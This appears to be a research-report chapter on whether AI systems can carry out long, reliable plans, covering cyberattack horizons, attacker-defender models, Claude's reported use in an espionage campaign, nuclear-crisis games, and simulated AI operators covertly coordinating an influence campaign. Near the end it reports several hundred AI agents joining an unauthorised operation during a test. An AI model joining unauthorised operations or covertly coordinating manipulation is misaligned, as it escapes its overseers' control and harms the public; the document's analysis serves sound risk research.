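A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve attempts may still fail fairly often, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would produce such a run about one time in twenty. The difference between 78% and 99% matters a great deal for plans that must not fail.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems on software tasks, measures reliability with *time horizons*. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would take, and the model may be much faster or slower. In late 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes.

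If a plan has ten parts, each as long as the model's 50% horizon, each part succeeds half the time and the whole plan works about once in a thousand attempts. If each part succeeded 80% of the time, the plan would work about one time in nine. For the plan to work 90% of the time, each part would have to succeed 99% of the time. METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results, and on the curve through the two figures for Opus 4.5, the 90% horizon would be about seven minutes and the 99% horizon about seven seconds. The 99% figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it lies far outside the range where such a curve can be trusted. Still, a 50% horizon is clearly a poor guide to what a model could do in a plan that allows no mistakes.

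A thief may not need such reliability. If an attack works 30% of the time and he can try it on ten similar companies, he has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Mythos Preview's first result was therefore good enough for some criminals, but not for anyone who had to succeed against a particular target on the first attempt.

The longest horizons are hard to measure. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks could not give reliable figures above that. AISI has the same difficulty with the separate set of short cyber tasks it uses for its own horizon estimates. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take twelve, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. These results show that it can complete tasks of that length, but not how long a task would have to be before it started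 to fail.

The length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete is rising, but its current level is less clear. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above AISI's trend.

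### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. They also had to check the results, because Claude's output sometimes included passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as automated as Anthropic claimed, and criticised the company for not publishing the technical evidence others would need to check.

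Even a small human role could make a large difference. If each of 32 steps succeeds 96% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 27% of the time. If a person checks the work after every eight steps and can have a failed block repeated once, the chance rises to 72% with the same model. This assumes that the person notices the failure and that the victim does not. So a campaign with a few human checkpoints is weak evidence that the AI system could have managed alone.

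The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions more recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model ran most of the operation or that it wrote a convincing email.

### Ten flaws

So far this section has considered an AI system that only the attacker has. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe analysed what might happen when both sides invest more. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), they found that further investment tends to help attackers while the overall level is low and defenders once it is high. The attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, and when neither side has searched much, the defender has missed nearly all of them. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who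 searches thoroughly enough may eventually find them all.

Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, each finds the same share of the flaws, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. The attacker needs to find one flaw that the defender missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that there is at least one |
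|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

The two sides are equally skilled in every row, but their gains don't cancel out. When both go from finding 1% to finding 50%, the attacker can almost certainly break a program that used to be fairly safe. The program becomes fairly safe again if both then reach 99%.

The safety in the last row is easy to lose. If the attacker finds 99% and the defender only 90%, the attacker's chance goes back up from 9% to 65%. The number of flaws may not stay constant. Murphy and Stone point out that companies keep adding features, and that even repairs can introduce new flaws. If AI helps people write far more software, there will be more code to search for flaws.

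### Defences that lose their value

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an arms race in which high investment is less favourable to the defender. In the model, the attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's tools less effective, because attackers study whatever defence is in place. If a company is good at detection, attackers put their effort into evasion.

A simplified version of Bono's formula gives the chance of a break-in as *A*/(*A* + 1 + *eD*), where *A* is the strength of the attack, *D* is how much the defender has invested, and *e* is how effective each unit of that investment is. At first *A* and *e* are both 1. Then the attacker improves, which doubles *A* and halves *e*.

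| Defender's investment (*D*) | Chance of a break-in before | Chance after the attacker improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 17% | 40% |
| 10 | 8% | 25% |

The attacker's improvement raises the risk by a third for a defender that has invested nothing, but triples it for the defender that has invested most, because that defender has more defence to erode. A defender's initial advantage can therefore shrink as its own investment grows. The defender that has invested most is still by far the safest of the three, so the model gives no reason to spend less.

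Under Bono's assumptions, the race settles at the same point wherever it starts. Where that point lies depends largely on whether an attack in one place improves detection everywhere else. If it does, the number of places the defender has to protect doesn't matter. Otherwise, the defender's effort can be spread so thin that it has little effect. But each company has more reason to pay for its own protection, which partly just diverts attackers to other companies, than to share what it learns. Bono argues this last point from general economic reasoning rather than deriving it formally, and nobody has fitted the model to real attacks.

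Garfinkel and Dafoe's result and Bono's can both be true, because they concern different kinds of work. Once a company has repaired a flaw, an attacker can't undo the repair by studying it, but a detection tool may stop working as soon as attackers learn to avoid it. If that is right, a shared gain in AI should help defenders most when they use it to make repairs.

### Updates that wait

Both models assume that defenders respond, but Murphy and Stone argue that many don't. They describe "trailing-edge organisations", which run old software, have few security staff and install security updates late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Haigh now advises organisations to repair exposed systems within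 hours.

This neglect was partly reasonable, because skilled attackers were scarce and there were more badly protected companies than they had time to attack. Suppose that an attack on a small firm has a 10% chance of earning $5,000, so it is worth $500 on average. A criminal who has to pay an expert $5,000 for the work will leave the firm alone, so the price of human labour protects it. He would profit on average if the attack instead cost $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. That figure excludes the cost of getting into the network and collecting the money, and the public version of the model has safeguards against such use.

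Slow repairs also undo the defender's advantage in the ten-flaw example. If AI tools reveal 99% of the flaws to both sides, but a company has repaired only a third of those, the attacker can still use six or seven. The NCSC has forecast a "digital divide" of this kind. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a large proportion of systems to become more vulnerable.

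### Three weeks' head start

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start over attackers. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that run widely used software and services, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable system. According to Epoch AI, participants received the stronger of the two versions.

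The programme did find flaws. CyberScoop reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the programme from the start, published 26 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, covering 75 separate problems. In a typical month it published fewer than five. This burst fits either half of the ten-flaw table. If later searches with equally good models find fewer and fewer flaws, that would suggest the stock of flaws is running down.

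But the head start was short. AISI reported GPT-5.5's first full completions about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and Axios wrote that the defenders' lead was disappearing faster than expected. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, take longer to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of them, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. With a gap of four to seven months, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026, although AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat so large a jump. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

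A large software company can repair a serious flaw in a few months, and everyone who installs the repair benefits. A hospital or a town council probably cannot replace a system that nobody maintains any more in that time. Through Glasswing, Anthropic chose which defenders got an advantage, and they were the ones who were already best prepared.

### No second attempt

AISI could reset its networks after every failure. An attacker on these networks also learns quickly whether an attempt has worked, because a password, for example, either works or fails. Murphy and Stone point out that this makes cyberattack skills unusually easy to train, since a developer can set up many practice attacks and reward the successful ones.

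Politics offers much less feedback of this kind. The Turkish plotters had already seized General Akar when they found out that he would not lead them, and they could not restart the coup with another general. A politician may have to wait years to learn whether a promise was sincere. Rapid progress in hacking is therefore only weak evidence of equal progress in political strategy.

Some of the skill AI systems show in long cyber operations may carry over to other fields. AISI saw the Astra models form and test hypotheses, combine what they learned from different systems and build their own tools, over runs that usually lasted many hours. Strategic ability in any field includes staying on course for that long. It also includes adapting when an opponent responds, which AISI's networks hardly tested because no human defender ever responded.

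Hacking could also be one step in a political plan. Forethought suggests that if armies come to depend on autonomous weapons, a group able to disable or take over enough of them at once might decide a constitutional crisis. The attack would have to work the first time, so the relevant measure would be something like a 99% horizon.

### What changes when anyone can rent a hacker

Skilled people could carry out long network attacks before AI systems could, but the expense kept such attacks fairly rare. For people without those skills, AI systems have changed what is feasible. The systems' earlier failures are unusually well documented. No model finished The Last Ones before April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy.

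Attackers and defenders can use much the same models. Rival companies' models are weeks apart in ability, and open models are months behind closed ones. The gap is wider between organisations that act on what the models find and those that don't. Organisations with good security teams may gain an advantage over attackers, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's result suggests, while slower organisations become worth attacking for the first time.

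AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from AISI and the NCSC, describes how it could also help defenders strengthen systems and detect threats. Fixing a flaw still takes as long as an organisation needs to test the update and accept the interruption. Haigh said that attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, but that detection helps only if somebody reacts in time.

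Nobody has yet counted how many real break-ins AI has caused or prevented. Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. The losses would extend beyond the companies. When Engadget reported the December results, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, had been down for days after a hack that used AI.

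## Experiments with AI strategists and groups of AI agents

Nobody defended AISI's simulated networks while the AI systems were attacking them. But opponents respond in a struggle for power, and a plan on the scale of the 1914 mobilisation also needs many participants. To make such plans newly feasible, AI systems would have to be good at strategy against capable opponents and at coordinating very many agents on one plan. Researchers have begun to test both abilities, mostly in games and simulations.

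### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both sides declared an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action didn't have to match the declared intention. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A running score represented territory, and a side that got five points ahead won outright. Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

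The table shows wins and losses against the other two models.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 that had no deadline and lost all three that had one. The same models played in both sets of games, so a difference in general ability can't explain the results. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and its opponents came to expect that. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one of these games, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won.

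Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training rewarded restraint, but he could not check this. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios. If Payne is right about the training, the games without a deadline illustrate Christiano's point that scruples can be a disadvantage.

Acting as the aggressor gave little clear advantage. The aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, but if the two roles were equally good, it would still win 10 or more about 41% of the time.

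No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Payne found this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules probably explain part of it. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A model that conceded would therefore usually have lost territory, whereas a real government might end a crisis by offering something its rival wanted.

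### Equal players, unequal results

The three games between identical models come closest to a contest between perfectly matched strategists. When Claude played itself, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. Two turns later, the trailing copy threatened an all-out nuclear strike while the other made a milder threat, and the trailing copy won outright. The GPT-5.2 game lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side did more than signal that it might use nuclear weapons. The Gemini game ended in nine turns. Equal skill did not guarantee a stalemate in these games, though each model played itself only once and the scenarios differed.

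These games don't show what happens when both sides improve. To test that, researchers would have to play the same scenarios many times with an older model on both sides, then with a newer one on both sides. They would have to compare who won, how often either side won outright, and how much damage both suffered. If stronger models raised the share of outright wins from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 90 games for each pairing to have a good chance of detecting the change, more than four times as many as Payne ran in total.

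Other game studies have not filled this gap. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had language models play a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Larger models did better, but their main opponents were two small models, so the study measured a mostly one-sided gain. In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models played 54 one-on-one matches of a strategy game in which neither side could see everything. Most matches ended when one side launched the only nuclear weapon, which the paper attributes largely to rules that made launches secret and simultaneous.

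*Age of LLM* also found a weak link between winning and making fewer illegal moves. More than half of the illegal moves came from errors in tracking the state of the game. GPT-5.5 lost none of its seven matches, and it did well more through consistency than through long deliberation. This fits the simple model of a thirty-step plan, though seven matches is a small sample.

There is some evidence that a model's style of play can persist after an upgrade. Payne compared his results with an earlier tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which older models from the same three companies made nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a game about whether to cooperate or betray. OpenAI's models were very cooperative even when opponents exploited them, Google's were ruthless, and Anthropic's were flexible. Their play resembled that in the nuclear games, which suggests that two factions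 could both get better models and still differ in how readily they attack.

Results from these experiments call for caution, partly because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, in many versions, and repeated every prompt five times with the possible answers in random order. The models advised on single decisions and did not play each other. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns and contained more than 30 such choices. If he replayed the same 21 games, many might end differently.

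### What a menu of moves leaves out

All these games gave the models a list of permitted moves, so no model could discover an action that nobody had thought possible. The games tested whether a model could choose well among known options, which is mostly a relative advantage, and not whether it could cross a feasibility threshold.

Payne's games carried out orders almost automatically, except that an accident rule sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had intended. No general refused to attack, no ally changed sides, and no crowd came into the streets. The Turkish coup plotters of 2016 failed largely because people did things like these. The games also had only two players, and Payne lists crises with several parties as future work.

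Politicians can also change the game by calling an early election, bringing in a mediator or leaking a document. These experiments don't show whether a model that wins within fixed rules would be poor at this or much better than anyone expects.

### Seventeen players and one number

Large plans need coordination among allies as well as strategy against opponents. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies such coordination with a guessing game. Each player picks a number without seeing the others' choices, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn either whether their total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. They have 15 rounds and cannot talk to each other, like plotters who dare not communicate.

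Maini and colleagues compared groups of AI agents with groups of people from an earlier experiment. The table gives the average number of rounds each type of group needed, with an unsolved game counted as 15 rounds. The ranges cover four models, most tested both with and without instructions to reason step by step.

| Players | What they learn each round | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Exact error | 4.3 | 5.0–11.3 |
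| 2–3 | Too high or too low | 9.3 | 6.7–9.0 |
| 4–7 | Exact error | 8.7 | 8.1–15.0 |
| 4–7 | Too high or too low | 10.8 | 7.6–12.5 |
| 10–17 | Exact error | 11.1 | 11.6–15.0 |
| 10–17 | Too high or too low | 12.9 | 12.4–14.6 |

The AI agents were sometimes slower than people, but in small groups that learned only whether they were too high or too low, every model tested was faster than the human average. People improved over a session, while the models mostly did not. With this type of feedback, people needed about 0.9 fewer rounds in each successive game.

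The AI agents also tended to overreact. If a group's total was 30 too low, people would on average add about 23 between them and end up 7 short, while the AI agents would add about 42 and overshoot by 12. People often avoided this by leaving the adjusting to others. In large groups with exact feedback, 19% of human players kept the same number for a whole game, which no AI agent did.

This matters for plans with many participants because each agent's correction can disrupt everyone else's. But the models were fairly old by 2026, and Maini and colleagues found that extra training made another model more likely to keep its number unchanged. A group that can talk or has a leader can also divide the work more easily.

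### When more agents help

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents helps with some kinds of work and harms others. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and their answers were then combined. In the other three, a central agent directed them, they discussed the task among themselves, or both.

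| Task | Worst team compared with one agent | Best team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Results on the sixth set, which used typed computer commands, were mixed.

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read regulatory filings while another looks for news. The best type of team raised the average score from 35% to 63%. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, arranged the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to checking supplies that everyone could already see, and a third to the remaining work. Only the third agent's work was needed. The teams' messages also took effort that a single agent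 could have spent on the task.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, which makes the comparison fair. A rich faction could give each additional agent its own budget, so the losses might be smaller in practice. Even with more money, though, it would still have to finish some steps of a plan before starting the next.

By this reasoning, large groups of agents should be most useful for plans with many separate parts. Hungary's government needed dozens of new laws, and agents could have drafted most of them at the same time. Agents could not have sped up the Nazi takeover as much, because it depended on taking the steps in the right order.

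The number of possible conversations also grows quickly. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Connecting a thousand agents through a central one takes only a thousand connections and allows the central agent to catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs that coordination errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times when a central agent checked them, though the difference in how many tasks failed was much smaller. A central agent is also a weakness in a secret plan, because anyone who gains access to it could read everything.

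### Ten agents who know their friends

Agents may be able to work together with very little discussion. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network with 50 AI agents. Ten were operators, whose job was to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

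The researchers tried three arrangements. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who the other operators were. In the third, the operators periodically met in a private channel to review their results and propose tactics, and a separate agent chose the most popular proposals.

As the operators got more information, they shared each other's posts more, wrote more similarly and spread the hashtag faster. But they coordinated nearly as much when they only knew who was on their side as when they met to agree on tactics. Investigators who look for a campaign's planning messages might therefore find hardly any.

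Other evidence could still give the campaign away. Each operator knew all the others, so anyone who could read one operator's instructions could identify the whole group. Orlando and colleagues measured signs of coordination, such as operators sharing the same posts, that researchers also look for in real campaigns. Better coordination might make a group easier to detect, but nobody in the simulation was trying to detect it. The ordinary users were also AI agents, so the simulation doesn't show how real people would respond.

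A January 2026 article in *Science* forecasts a much larger danger from malicious "AI swarms". These would be groups of agents with lasting online identities that join communities, adapt to people's reactions and make a minority opinion look widely shared. The forecast is plausible, since single AI systems can already change people's opinions temporarily, and simulated operators can coordinate. But the article did not measure a swarm's effect on an election or community.

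METR reported that several hundred AI agents joined an unauthorised operation during a test in July 2026. We can't tell from one incident how reliably a group that large would carry out a long plan someone gave it.

### Tools for people who have to respond

The people who might stop a seizure of power usually have trouble coordinating too. Most Turkish officers did not know what the others would do, and Hungary's opposition parties had little time to read new laws before parliament passed them. AI could help such people organise, but most of the tools for this are still proposals.

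| What the tool would do | Who could use it | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Interview each member of a group and draft a position that most can accept | Protest groups, parties, legislators | Early versions exist |
| Compare officials' public claims with internal records | Auditors, investigators | Current AI can do the basic work, but somebody has to obtain the records |
| Negotiate on behalf of each side | Opposition parties, rival governments | People can try it for minor matters, but it is not secure enough for important ones |
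| Find strangers who share a concern | Citizens | Current AI could probably do it, but the data would also be useful for surveillance |
| Check that a rival is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets | Governments, companies | Not yet reliable enough |

The best-known example of the first kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which researchers tested in 2024. It turns people's individual opinions into a group statement, then revises the statement after they criticise it.

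Some useful tools would hardly need AI. Suppose that each of 100 officers would refuse an illegal order if at least 59 others did the same. They would all refuse together, but it is dangerous for any of them to ask the rest. A system could collect their answers privately and reveal the result only if at least 60 agreed. This would remove much of the uncertainty that lets a small group of plotters claim to speak for the whole army, but the officers would have to trust the system not to report to the plotters or the government.

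A plotter could use the same system to find 60 officers willing to join a coup. Plotters can also choose when to start, whereas defenders might have only one night to respond. Defenders would benefit only if they had already set up the system and learned to trust it.

AI might give overseers a more lasting advantage in reading and checking documents. A parliamentary committee could use many agents at once to search 200 laws for dangerous combinations, because the work can be partly divided, like the financial analysis that Kim and colleagues tested. The committee would still need enough votes to stop the laws.

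### What has happened outside a simulation

People ran influence campaigns and negotiated their way through nuclear crises long before AI. A long political plan carried out by thousands of agents with hardly any human staff would be new. Orlando and colleagues have shown a small part of this, with ten operators and only in simulation. The July incident suggests that larger groups can act together outside a simulation, but it was not a political plan.

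All sides gained strategic ability in Payne's games because he chose comparable models, but in the simulated influence campaign only one side had agents working together. Real factions can often rent the same models, but the richer one can run more agents, which would help it most if its plan had many separate parts.

In Payne's simulated crises, both sides tried to predict and respond to each other's moves, but their predictions were sometimes badly wrong as a deadline approached. Nobody tried to counter the simulated influence campaign. Outside simulations, tools that help citizens and legislators organise are at an early stage, and nobody has tested them during an attempt to seize power.

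None of these experiments changed who held power in a real country. In the simulated crises, sides of comparable ability did not reach a stable balance. One side won outright in 18 or 19 of the 21 games (Payne gives both counts), and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21. The score recorded territory and the rules tracked losses of military strength, but neither counted civilian deaths.
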